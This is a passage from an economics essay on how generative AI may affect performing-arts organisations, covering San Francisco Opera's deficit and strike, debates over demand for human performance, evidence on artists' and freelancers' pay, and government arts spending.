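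The size of the deficit was also in dispute. The company's tax return for the year to July 2025 shows revenue of $82.8m and expenses of $89.1m, a gap of $6.3m rather than $15m. The endowment may explain the difference. Beyer reports that the company drew $30m from a fund of about $300m. If that was one year's draw, it was about 10 percent of the fund, while many endowments spend about 5 percent a year, which here would be $15m. Management may be counting the other $15m as the deficit.

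The historian Steven Mintz thinks the case supports Baumol's argument. In *How to Save Opera, the Grandest of the Arts* (2026), he points out that ticket sales covered about 17 percent of operating expenses ($13.8m of $82.6m). He concludes that the deficit is "not therefore evidence of poor management". He wants opera companies to share the cost of theaters and orchestras with universities and conservatories.

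Mintz is probably right about the full sixty years, but the cost disease does not explain the last few. The players' minimum was $95,284 in the 2018–19 season and has risen 24 percent in the seven years since, while prices rose 19.5 percent in the last five of those years alone. The musicians' real pay has hardly changed, and when they went on strike they asked only for pay that kept up with the cost of living. A theater whose real wages also stayed nearly flat would be on the no-growth path in the table.

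The company is staging six productions this season, down from twelve in 2008, according to the San Francisco Opera Orchestra's *Message to Friends*. Management says the orchestra's contract was designed for a volume of work that the company can no longer afford. In Felton's terms, the orchestra gives fewer performances for each paid week, so it costs more per performance even when nobody gets a raise.

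Management concluded from this that it should pay for fewer weeks, while the musicians wanted more performances, longer runs of the productions that sell out, and some cheaper semi-staged operas. The musicians said that twice in two decades the deficit had been larger after a round of cuts than before it. Last and Wetzel's findings on German theaters partly support them, since extra nights of an existing production were cheap there and shrinking raised the cost per seat. But an extra night in San Francisco helps the budget only if ticket sales and gifts cover the cost of the crew, soloists and chorus, and neither side published figures showing whether they would.

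In this case, the AI boom appears mainly as a source of gifts. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori recently pledged several million dollars over several years. The number of people giving six or seven figures a year has risen from 43 to 74. Technology money may also have raised local rents and prices, and so the income a musician needs to live there. However, the musicians did not mention AI in their message, and management said its troubles began long before the boom.

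The money also reached the city's musicians unevenly. A year earlier, the San Francisco Symphony (2025) had agreed to raise its players' pay by 15 percent over three years. Players in the Symphony and the opera orchestra bargain through the same branch of the musicians' union and face the same rents. Their employers' finances and workloads differ, and in the short run those differences seem to have mattered more than the wider labor market.

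San Francisco Opera's musicians went on strike half an hour before the curtain on opening night, September 12. KQED's *SF Opera, Musicians Reach Tentative Agreement, Ending Strike* (2026) reports five canceled performances. On September 17 the two sides announced a tentative four-year contract, which runs to July 2030, without publishing its pay terms. If AI does push up pay in the rest of the economy before then, most of the effect on the musicians' pay will come only in the next negotiation.

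## Will audiences pay for human performance when machine-made culture is cheap?

A theater whose payroll rises every year can still balance its books if its audience also spends more every year. In most of the invented theater's accounts so far, earnings have grown only half as fast as wages. Alex Imas, an economist from the University of Chicago, thinks AI will increase spending on live performance and many other services performed by people. About a month after he published his main essay on the subject, The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had made him its "Director of AGI Economics". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

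### Imas's relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses farming as his model. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and their money and labor went into other things. Imas expects the same to happen to whatever AI learns to produce. Cheaper goods raise people's real income, and as income rises they want different things as well as more things. Many of the different things belong to what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value depends partly on being provided by a person. He includes live performers, along with nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, personal chefs and tailors.

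Imas considers the cost disease "a feature, not a bug", because a society that spends more and more on services that resist automation keeps people employed in them. He claims that spending and jobs in rich countries will move toward the relational sector, though he thinks workers' share of national income may well shrink.

Services may have grown as a share of rich economies because of the price effect Baumol described, or because of an income effect, in which people want more services as they get richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated the two using data on American and Indian households and on 39 countries since the Second World War. They found that income effects account for most of the shift, and Imas puts the share at over 75 percent.

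That is encouraging for theaters, since it suggests that people want more services as they get richer and don't merely put up with the rising cost. But services include streaming subscriptions as well as live performances. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) is more relevant to live performance because it looks at how much labor goes into what people buy. Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods and services. Imas cites a 2022 government survey in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall. The ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education, so these take up a larger share of a rich household's budget than of a poor one's.

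Imas also thinks people might want a human maker because part of the appeal of owning something is that other people want it and can't have it. *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2020) models this idea. In the paper's experiments, people offered roughly twice as much for an item once they learned that some others, picked at random, had no chance of getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when there was one copy instead of many, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI-made prints because people feel that AI could always produce another.

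Those percentages compare one copy with many copies, so they don't show how much more people would pay for a human print than for an AI print. They also apply to theater only up to a point. A performance happens once, in front of a fixed number of seats, but exclusivity adds value only to shows that people can't get into. In another essay, *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas asks whether anyone would pay $6,500 to see an AI perform an album as good as Taylor Swift's. Probably nobody would, but that is better evidence of demand for Taylor Swift than for a repertory company. A reader of the essay replied that AI would wipe out the middle, with more people making art and fewer making a lasting name.

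### A thousand years of singing

The economist Philip Trammell had published a less hopeful answer a few weeks before Imas's main essay, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with the best case for human work, which he expresses as a formula for how much a person enjoys life:

$$u = 10\,(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

In this imaginary economy, machine-made goods ($K$) can add up to 10 units of enjoyment and human services ($L$) only 1, so people care far more about goods. But each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and machines can multiply goods endlessly while the number of human performers stays about the same. With 5 units of goods and 1 of human services per person, people spend about half their income on human services. If goods rise to 10 units and human services stay at 1, that share rises to about 99 percent.

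Trammell doesn't believe this will happen, because the formula allows for more goods but no new kinds of goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who points out that horses, cheese and yurts will get easier to produce, while a song will always take a singer the same time. The formula implies that singing should eventually have taken over the economy. A thousand years later, singing makes up almost none of it, because people invented new kinds of goods such as cars and smartphones. In the United States, the arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent of the economy, and the pay of everyone who works in them makes up less than 0.6 percent.

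Imas replied that factories beat artisans because most households were still too poor to turn down the cheap version. Once the cheap version costs almost nothing, he expects people to behave more like today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art by particular artists. Trammell answered in the comments that today's rich choose among today's goods. He argued that the spending habits of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would tell us little about how an American on $40,000 spends money now. He also used Hubmer's work against Imas. Rich households do favor labor-intensive products, but labor's share of American income has fallen as the country got richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

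The history of the arts supports Trammell's view. Bakker found that live entertainment shrank between 1900 and 1938 while Americans grew richer. It lost ground to film, the kind of new product Trammell has in mind. Imas could still be right about the relational sector as a whole. By his count, its larger categories, such as education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million Americans. But a boom in nursing and teaching would not fill theaters, and it would raise the pay that theaters have to match.

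Trammell's other objection concerns time, which a theater can't discount. He changes the formula so that $L$ is the share of a person's time spent with human performers and $N$ is the quality of what machines offer instead:

$$u = (1 - L)\,N\,(1 - e^{-K}) + L$$

If $N(1 - e^{-K})$ is greater than 1, an hour with a human performer gives less enjoyment than the hour at home it replaces, and people stay home even if the ticket is free. Trammell notes that people already spend much more in total on movies than on live theater, even though a theater ticket usually costs more.

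The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that each extra hour of screen time is as enjoyable as the last. Someone who has spent six evenings at home may want to go out on the seventh, however good the entertainment at home is. But the formula does explain why cheaper tickets may not bring people back. A play takes up an evening, plus the journey, and as home entertainment improves, people give up more enjoyment each year by going out.

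### Who made it, and who cares?

Theatergoers can see that the actors are human, but with a picture, a poem or a recording, people must trust a label or guess, and they often guess wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median score was 60 percent, compared with an average of 50 percent for random guessing. Participants thought their own favorite was human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while others who judged the same pictures thought so 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent picked an AI picture as their favorite.

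People rate creative work lower when they know AI made it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, described in Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Learning that AI had written a text lowered readers' ratings by 6.2 percent on average, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the effect. The gap can be much larger for visual art. In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art labeled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labeled as human-made. Comparison with AI art may even help human artists. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people thought more of an artist's contribution to a work made jointly with AI if they had first looked at art that AI made alone. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they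 would pay more for human-made creative work.

People say they value human work more, but that premium mostly disappears when they spend their own money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew AI had. Everyone then stated the most they would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. The experimenters drew a price at random and charged it to anyone whose limit was at least that high, so nobody could gain by lying. Readers who knew about the AI thought the story clearly worse, especially in authenticity and literary merit, but their bids were only 0.2 cents lower, a difference of about 1 percent that could easily be chance. Even the 36 percent who claimed to value human writing more didn't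 pay more for it.

Abel and Johnson tested one AI story under two labels, so their study can't show how people choose between work made by humans and work made by AI. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that choice with computer games. In the summer of 2026, amateurs and 180 professionals from creative industries designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, with three rounds to improve each game. A language model also designed games, from a single prompt and with no chance to test them. In the first of the paper's three studies, players offered an average of 47 cents to play one of the AI's games for a minute and 37 cents to play a person's. The professionals' games received higher quality ratings than the amateurs' but lower ratings than the AI's.

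Labels made no difference here either. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human ones when players didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human games. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the amateur designers expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

A one-minute game is very different from an opera, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their result extends to superstar markets such as music and books. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, people bid only after they had started the story. Even so, the two experiments used real payments and had similar results, and I would give them more weight than surveys about what people say they would pay. There is similar evidence from a real marketplace for images. According to the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI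 & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), Samuel Goldberg found that AI images expanded that market and improved quality, but crowded out much of the work made without AI and pushed the rest into niches.

Imas and Mandel's participants also bid money for prints, and they cared more about exclusivity when a person had made the print. The difference may lie in the product, since anyone can copy a game or a story at no cost, whereas a print can be the only one. Live performance is closer to the print, but that protects only the people the audience comes to see. Cinema audiences accepted the loss of live orchestras because they had come for the film. Many audiences today would probably accept a recorded score in place of the band at a musical, whatever they say in surveys, but they would be much less likely to accept a recording in place of the singers.

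### Full arenas and falling sales

Recorded music gives some evidence of how listeners respond when AI work is plentiful. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of such music were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties. If 85 percent were also fraudulent in 2026, real listeners gave AI tracks less than half a percent of Deezer's streams. That figure partly reflects Deezer's decision to label AI tracks and keep them out of its recommendations, and it might be very different on a service that recommended them.

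The largest live businesses are growing. Live Nation, the concert promoter, drew a record 159 million fans in 2025 and took in more than $25bn (Candelon, Andres and Manchon 2026, *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*). London's West End sold over 17.5 million seats that year, nearly 15 percent more than before the pandemic (Noell 2026, *The experience economy keeps defying expectations*), or about 2.3 percent more a year if the comparison is with 2019. Noell's firm, Providence Equity Partners, estimates that concerts, theater, live sports and trade shows could grow from roughly $700bn in 2024 to $1tn by 2030, but it has a stake in the forecast because it owns most of a sports and entertainment agency.

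Subsidized arts organizations are having a harder time. McLennan (2026) wrote in July in *AJ Chronicles*, a weekly survey of arts news, that a collapse was under way across the sector, but he also noted exceptions. The Pittsburgh Symphony has added $7m of predictable revenue to its budget by playing film scores live at movie screenings. Attendance at its main classical series is up 14 percent, though sales for its light pops concerts keep falling.

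McLennan attributes institutions' success to selling an occasion. His examples include the 80,000 people who waited in an online queue for up to nine hours to see the Bayeux Tapestry, and the Sphere in Las Vegas, a venue that took in $386.4m in the first three months of 2026. Young Americans also go to the movies more than any other generation. These examples should worry anyone who relies on the boom in going out to protect performers, because people can want to be in a room with others without wanting a person on the stage. The tapestry and the cinema have no live performers, and much of what people go to the Sphere for is the screen itself.

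Pop concerts and festivals sold badly in the summer of 2026, and McLennan cites an analyst who blamed ticket prices, calling them obscene. If even stars, who had raised their prices for decades, are now reaching a limit, less famous performers can't count on charging more every year.

### How fast can a theater's earnings grow?

The invented theater sells about the same number of seats every year, so its earnings can grow only as fast as its prices, unless it has empty seats to fill. How fast it can raise prices without losing anyone depends on how demand responds to income and to price:

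growth of price with the same audience = (income elasticity × growth of incomes − yearly loss of demand to rivals) ÷ size of the price elasticity

Felton estimated an income elasticity of 1.4 and a price elasticity of −0.85 for American orchestras. If incomes grow 2 percent a year and rival entertainment draws away no demand, the theater could raise prices by about 3.3 percent a year. If better entertainment at home takes away 1 percent of demand each year, that falls to 2.1 percent. If it takes away 2 percent, the figure is only about 0.9 percent, and the theater's earnings return to the slow growth assumed in the earlier accounts.

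Felton's income elasticity may be too high. If it were 0.5, with no loss to rivals, prices could grow by 1.2 percent a year. The formula also gives implausible results when demand barely responds to price. For subscribers in Felton's data, it gives nearly 7 percent a year, which no orchestra could sustain for a decade because subscribers would eventually react to the increases. Felton's orchestras raised their real prices by about 4.5 percent a year, but attendance was falling by the end.

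The theater's earnings after ten years would be $5.52m if they grew 1 percent a year, $6.09m at 2 percent and $6.72m at 3 percent. The table compares these figures with the three most important cost levels.

| Illustration: earnings gap in year 10, $m in today's money | Earnings +1% a year | Earnings +2% a year | Earnings +3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages +2% a year, no AI savings | 6.34 | 5.77 | 5.14 |
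| Wages +2% a year, supporting work halved | 4.81 | 4.24 | 3.62 |
| Wages +3% a year, supporting work halved | 5.72 | 5.15 | 4.52 |

Raising earnings growth from 1 to 3 percent narrows the gap by $1.20m in year ten, compared with $1.52m from the office savings when wages grow 2 percent. But the savings run out, while audience spending can keep growing. If wages still rise 2 percent a year after the savings end, the theater's costs go up by about $0.18m in the next year. Earnings growth of 3 percent adds $0.20m, so the gap keeps shrinking, but growth of 2 percent adds only $0.12m, so the gap starts to widen again.

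Filling empty seats would help only for a while. A theater that went from 80 to 95 percent full over ten years would increase its attendance by about 1.7 percent a year, and then it would have few seats left to fill.

This also depends on whose incomes rise. Suppose AI's gains go mostly to the owners of capital, and only the richest tenth of the theater's audience has more to spend. That tenth now pays about $0.5m a year if it buys average seats. For the theater's total earnings to grow 2 percent a year with no one else paying more, that tenth would have to pay about $1.6m by year ten, more than three times as much for the same seats. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* suggests that such inequality would still increase demand for some services, since about a quarter of the effect it measures comes from wider gaps between households' incomes. But a rich person needs only one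 seat at a performance, so the theater would have to collect most of the $1.6m as gifts.

Demand matters much less to organizations that earn little from tickets. A museum with free entry earns nothing from admissions, however much people want to visit. Ticket sales cover only about 17 percent of San Francisco Opera's operating expenses. If those expenses grew 1.7 percent a year, like the costs of a theater without AI, ticket sales would have to grow about 10 percent in the first year to cover the increase.

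## What has generative AI done to cultural jobs and pay so far?

The forecasts of pay and audience demand so far rest on models, experiments and older technologies. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have also had records of what happened to cultural workers. National statistics up to 2024 show no general fall in artists' earnings, but freelance markets show losses for writers, illustrators and translators. Neither source shows AI taking jobs from live performers, though many of them earn part of their living from work that AI can do.

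### Artists' pay before and after ChatGPT

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026), published in the Journal of Cultural Economics, tested whether pay and jobs got worse in the artistic occupations that language models can affect most. Christos Makridis is an economist at Arizona State University and a researcher for the polling company Gallup. He used a 2024 index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks a language model could plausibly do or help with. Scores vary widely within the arts, as Makridis showed in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for Gallup.

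| Occupation | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Disc jockeys, art directors, producers and directors | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Makridis followed these occupations from 2017 to 2024. In simplified form, a comparison of this kind is

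$$\ln y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \gamma_t + \beta_t E_o + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

Here $y_{ot}$ is pay, employment or hours in occupation $o$ in year $t$, and $E_o$ is the exposure score. The term $\alpha_o$ accounts for lasting differences between occupations, $\gamma_t$ accounts for changes that affected all artists in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{ot}$ is chance. The coefficient $\beta_t$ is the extra change associated with exposure. If it were −0.10 for pay in 2024, composers' pay would have fallen about 5 percent relative to actors', because their scores differ by 0.52.

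The method works only if the more and less exposed occupations would have followed the same trend without AI. The pandemic makes that doubtful. It closed theaters and dance companies, whose performers have the lowest exposure scores, and the performers' jobs came back when the buildings reopened.

Makridis combined three kinds of data because each misses some artists. The government's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics come from employers and count only payroll jobs, so they would not change if a freelance illustrator lost half their clients to AI. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's household survey, includes self-employed people and covers both hours and income. But it classifies people by the job that takes most of their time, so an actor who mostly waits tables counts as a waiter. Gallup surveys the same panel of workers repeatedly, and Makridis used its answers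 on AI from 2023 to 2025.

Earnings barely changed. In the payroll data, pay in the more exposed occupations did very slightly better after 2022, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the household data, exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, but some of that gain had disappeared by 2024. In an interview for W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis called the findings "somewhat positive" but acknowledged large standard errors.

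The results for employment are mixed. Some estimates show weaker job growth in 2023 in occupations exposed to AI, and others don't. Theaters that had reopened and were hiring actors and dancers again could have produced that pattern even if AI had no effect.

The result for hours was clearer, with artists in exposed occupations working more from 2022 through 2024. If their hours rise 4 percent and their yearly income stays the same, they earn almost 4 percent less per hour, which a comparison of yearly earnings would miss. But AI can't explain much of the initial rise, since ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022 and the main image generators for about half the year.

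About one in four artists in Gallup's panel used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. They used it mostly to find ideas, automate small tasks and pull information together. When Makridis followed the same people over time, taking up AI made little difference on average to their job satisfaction or burnout.

Exposure to AI does not mean replacement. A composer's exposure score is the same whether a model helps with the orchestration or lets an advertising agency do without a composer. Statistics Canada's *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence across selected cultural industries in Canada* (Mehdi, Allen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately assesses how much AI overlaps with cultural jobs and how far it complements them.

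The index also covers only language models, so we can learn little from it about image and voice generators. It measures tasks, not whether customers still want the work. A cinema violinist in 1928 would have scored close to zero because no machine could play the violin, but sound film ended the job.

The study is good evidence that artists' pay did not collapse in the first two years, but its findings may not hold after 2024 because models have improved enormously since then. Average pay in an occupation also excludes people who have left it.

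### Losses on the freelance market

Losses should appear first among freelancers, because clients can drop them from one week to the next. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, published by Brookings and written by Xiang Hui and colleagues, reported that freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after new AI tools came out in 2022. The declines were larger for experienced freelancers.

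Job advertisements fell much further. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that by July 2023 postings for writers on one platform had dropped by 30 percent. Postings for graphic designers and 3D modelers had dropped by 17 percent relative to those for manual work. Both results can be true because a copywriter who finds fewer writing jobs can bid for other work.

The newest figures come from researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, companies with a stake in the results. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT to what clients pay freelancers to do. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, content writing lost almost a third of its share of Upwork's job postings, falling from about 1.8 to 1.3 percent. Art and illustration lost about a tenth of its share, while the share for video and animation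 grew by about a sixth, to 10 percent.

An activity that gained share may still have lost jobs, because total postings on Upwork fell between early 2023 and early 2025.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) examined who gets the work that remains. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers, including programmers and accountants as well as artists, through 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. They built a model that predicted each freelancer's workload from their profile, credentials, client ratings and hourly rate, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction and how that changed after ChatGPT came out.

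In the categories most exposed to generative AI, signals of skill and experience together lost about 7.8 percent of their weight with clients relative to unexposed categories, while price gained about 1.1 percent. Clients also moved toward cheaper freelancers. These changes are small but were largest at the end of the period, and they may be underestimates because the data exclude freelancers who had closed their accounts. Experienced illustrators can still find work in such a market but will struggle to charge more for their experience.

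Economists also disagree about AI's effect on employees in the wider economy. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), one study found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another found no systematic difference between more and less exposed jobs in government survey data, and a Danish study concluded that AI was not the main reason for falling employment among young workers. Most studies of freelance platforms have found a decline in exposed work.

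### Translators, illustrators and film crews

The evidence goes back furthest for translators, because machine translation competed with them well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 American local labor markets and found weaker translator employment after 2010 in places that used Google Translate more. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives their estimate as about 28,000 fewer jobs. At first, these were mostly jobs that employers never created. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, and their relative pay began to fall at about that time. The number of translators has dropped only recently.

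Many translators who still have work now correct a machine's draft for less money. One subtitler's pay fell from about $5 to $1.50 per minute of video after an agency switched to machine drafts, according to AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work, cutting demand for humans*. To earn as much per hour, the subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast. This is one person's experience, but it shows how AI can cut a translator's pay while employment statistics still count the translator as employed.

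The translation profession may also be losing its next generation. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Of the 48 who could supervise students on work placements, 23 had become less willing to or no longer would.

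The best data on illustrators cover what they publish, which is only indirect evidence of what they earn. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After the launch of a major image generator, illustrators who did not rely on AI posted less and their pictures received fewer bookmarks. The decline was steeper among those who drew characters that AI users had posted many pictures of. Comic artists lost less because the panels of a comic have to match in style, but that protection will weaken as image generators get better at keeping a style consistent.

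Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists on DeviantArt published 21 percent fewer works, relative to craft artists, after the site introduced an image generator. DeviantArt had also made artists' uploads available for AI training by default, so some of the fall may be due to artists protecting their work rather than losing their audience.

Film and television crews have lost far more jobs than AI can account for. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) puts the loss across all of California's creative industries at 114,000 jobs, or 14 percent, between late 2022 and 2025. About half of that loss matches the nationwide decline in the same industries, and the other half is specific to California, where housing and business costs are high. Streaming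 services also overspent on new programs and then cut back.

This calculation can't rule out AI as a cause, because any jobs AI destroyed across the whole industry would count as part of the national trend. The pattern across occupations is stronger evidence. Employment grew among writers and artists, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but fell among actors and dancers. Actors lose work when studios film less, even if their jobs score low on AI exposure.

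Otis College, a Los Angeles art school whose named sponsors include arts advocacy groups, foundations and a state senator, concluded that AI replaces tasks rather than workers. But a video editor it interviewed said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only for software. A count of people who lost their jobs to AI would not include assistants who were never hired.

### Surveys, fears and industry forecasts

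Unions and professional associations ran many of the widely reported surveys about AI and artists. These groups represent the people they survey, and several are campaigning for new laws.

The figures for voice actors come from *The State of Voiceover* (2026), a report by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) that its foundation sponsored, and from NAVA's press release in KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports the results of a Society of Authors survey of translators. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) and Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* cover a campaigning report in which five British creators' groups pooled their members' answers.

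Academics ran two other surveys. The University of Cambridge and the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) surveyed British novelists. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe.

| Who answered | Who ran the survey | Share blaming AI for lost work | Share blaming AI for lower income |
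|---|---|---|---|
| Voice actors | NAVA | 21% | – |
| British translators | Society of Authors | 36% | 43% |
| British photographers | Association of Photographers | 58% | – |
| British illustrators | Creators' groups | about 33% | – |
| British novelists | Cambridge and IFOW | – | 39% |
| Visual artists | Jiang and colleagues | – | 54% |

These percentages don't measure how much anyone lost, so a photographer who missed one booking counts the same as one who lost every client. People who are angry about AI are also more likely to respond, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They found that 85 percent of the visual artists they surveyed never use generative AI in their work, whereas one in four artists in Gallup's panel use it frequently. Recruitment through artists' own networks probably explains part of the gap. A third of British novelists use AI, mostly for tasks such as looking things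 up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

The share of voice actors reporting lost work in NAVA's surveys rose from 15 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. The rise is more informative than either figure alone. NAVA recruits respondents from its own contact list and from Facebook groups, which may exaggerate the losses, but actors can't report jobs they never heard about, which understates them. If those biases stayed roughly the same between the two surveys, the rise means that losses are spreading.

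More translators and novelists fear losses from AI than report them. Among the translators, 43 percent had lost income, but 77 percent expected AI to reduce it in future. Among the novelists, 39 percent had lost income, and 51 percent expected AI to replace them entirely. Industry forecasts are even weaker evidence of losses. The Association of Photographers was lobbying for legislation when it warned that AI could hollow out its industry within five years. Jiang and colleagues also cite a survey in which many managers in arts industries expected to need fewer workers. Those expectations carry some weight because managers decide whom to hire, but they are not measured job losses.

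There is little evidence on composers, although they have the highest exposure score. Some British musicians told the creators' groups that their incomes had halved. AI tracks still drew a small share of streams on Deezer, so composers whom listeners choose by name have probably lost little. Composers of background music for advertisements and online videos are at greater risk, because the clients who choose that music have to consider its price.

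### Performers with several jobs

Theater actors can lose part of the income that supports them even if theaters don't cut their fees. According to 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI*, acting income varies from month to month, and actors often have to choose between work they love and a commercial job that pays.

A hypothetical freelance singer earns $40,000 a year, with $16,000 from stage work, $10,000 from teaching, $8,000 from recording sessions and $6,000 from voicing advertisements. If AI takes half of the recording and advertising work, the singer loses $7,000, or nearly 18 percent of that income. To make up the loss on stage, the singer would have to earn 44 percent more there. That is unlikely while other displaced studio performers compete for the same live jobs, so some singers will eventually leave the profession.

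The same arithmetic applies to the invented theater. Suppose its performers cost $3m a year, half of its spending on live labor, and earn another $3m elsewhere, a third of it from recording, voice work and advertising. If AI halves their income from that work, they lose $0.5m a year. Advertisers and record companies had in effect been paying part of the cost of keeping the cast in the profession. Replacing the lost income would raise the theater's costs by 5 percent and use up about a third of what it saves in year ten by halving the cost of supporting work. The theater probably won't do this while it has plenty of applicants for every role.

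The effect on teaching is harder to predict. Private lessons look safer than studio work, because pupils pay partly for a teacher who is in the room and notices when they haven't practiced. But cheap AI tutors could take some of the beginners, and that loss would be harder on musicians who had already lost recording income. The small commercial jobs that AI threatens also give many performers their first paid experience. Baumol had the same worry about the vaudeville theaters where comedians once learned their trade.

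### Jobs and pay to 2031

Employment in live performance in the United States will probably change little over the next five years, with perhaps a three in four chance that it will be within 10 percent of today's level in 2031. If it falls further, the cause is more likely to be declining subsidies or weak ticket sales than software on stage. Recent contracts suggest that real pay for live work will grow by at most 1 percent a year. Performers' total incomes may still fall because they earn less from studio work.

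The forecast would be wrong if commercial musicals began to replace their bands with recordings, or if ticket sales grew while the number of paid performing weeks fell. If more actors and musicians auditioned for each job and fees did not rise, that would be an early sign that displaced studio workers are moving into live performance.

A theater with the same program will probably pay for 15 to 20 percent fewer hours of supporting work in 2031 than it does now. In the invented theater, hours fall almost 30 percent in the first five years. The forecast here is for a slower decline because arts organizations have been slow to change how they work, though the cuts could come faster once a few large organizations show how to make them. Freelance designers and copywriters will lose work first, since a theater can stop commissioning them without dismissing anyone. After that, most of the decline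 will come from theaters not replacing people who leave. If management and fundraising staff still account for about 14 percent of theaters' costs in 2031, as they do in TCG's accounts, this forecast is too high.

Makers of reproducible work face the largest losses, but the losses will be uneven. Paid demand for routine commissions, such as advertising copy, stock illustration, corporate narration, background music and commercial translation, will probably be at least a third lower in 2031 than in 2026. Content writing's share of Upwork postings fell by almost a third in a single year. Makers with a personal following should do much better, and some video and animation work may keep growing as cheaper tools encourage clients to commission more of it.

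The Census Bureau's household data for 2025 and later years will be the best test of this forecast for reproducible work, especially if economists look at hourly earnings and at people who leave an occupation. If the most exposed artists' hourly pay keeps pace with other artists' through 2028, and they are no more likely to leave their occupations, the forecast is too pessimistic. If their hourly pay falls behind while payroll figures hold steady, the losses that freelancers already report will have been an early sign of that decline.

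## Will governments spend more or less on the arts?

AI affects the earnings gap through costs, pay and ticket sales, and in much of Europe governments fill most of that gap. A growing economy can afford to keep filling it, but it is less certain that governments will, because arts budgets have followed the general state of public finances more closely than the cost of a performance.

### What governments spend now

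Governments in the European Union spent €201bn, or 1.2 percent of GDP, on recreation, culture and religion in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Government expenditure on recreation, culture and religion* (2025). Cultural services such as theaters, museums and libraries received roughly €80bn, or 0.5 percent of GDP, and the rest went to sport, broadcasting, churches and similar services.

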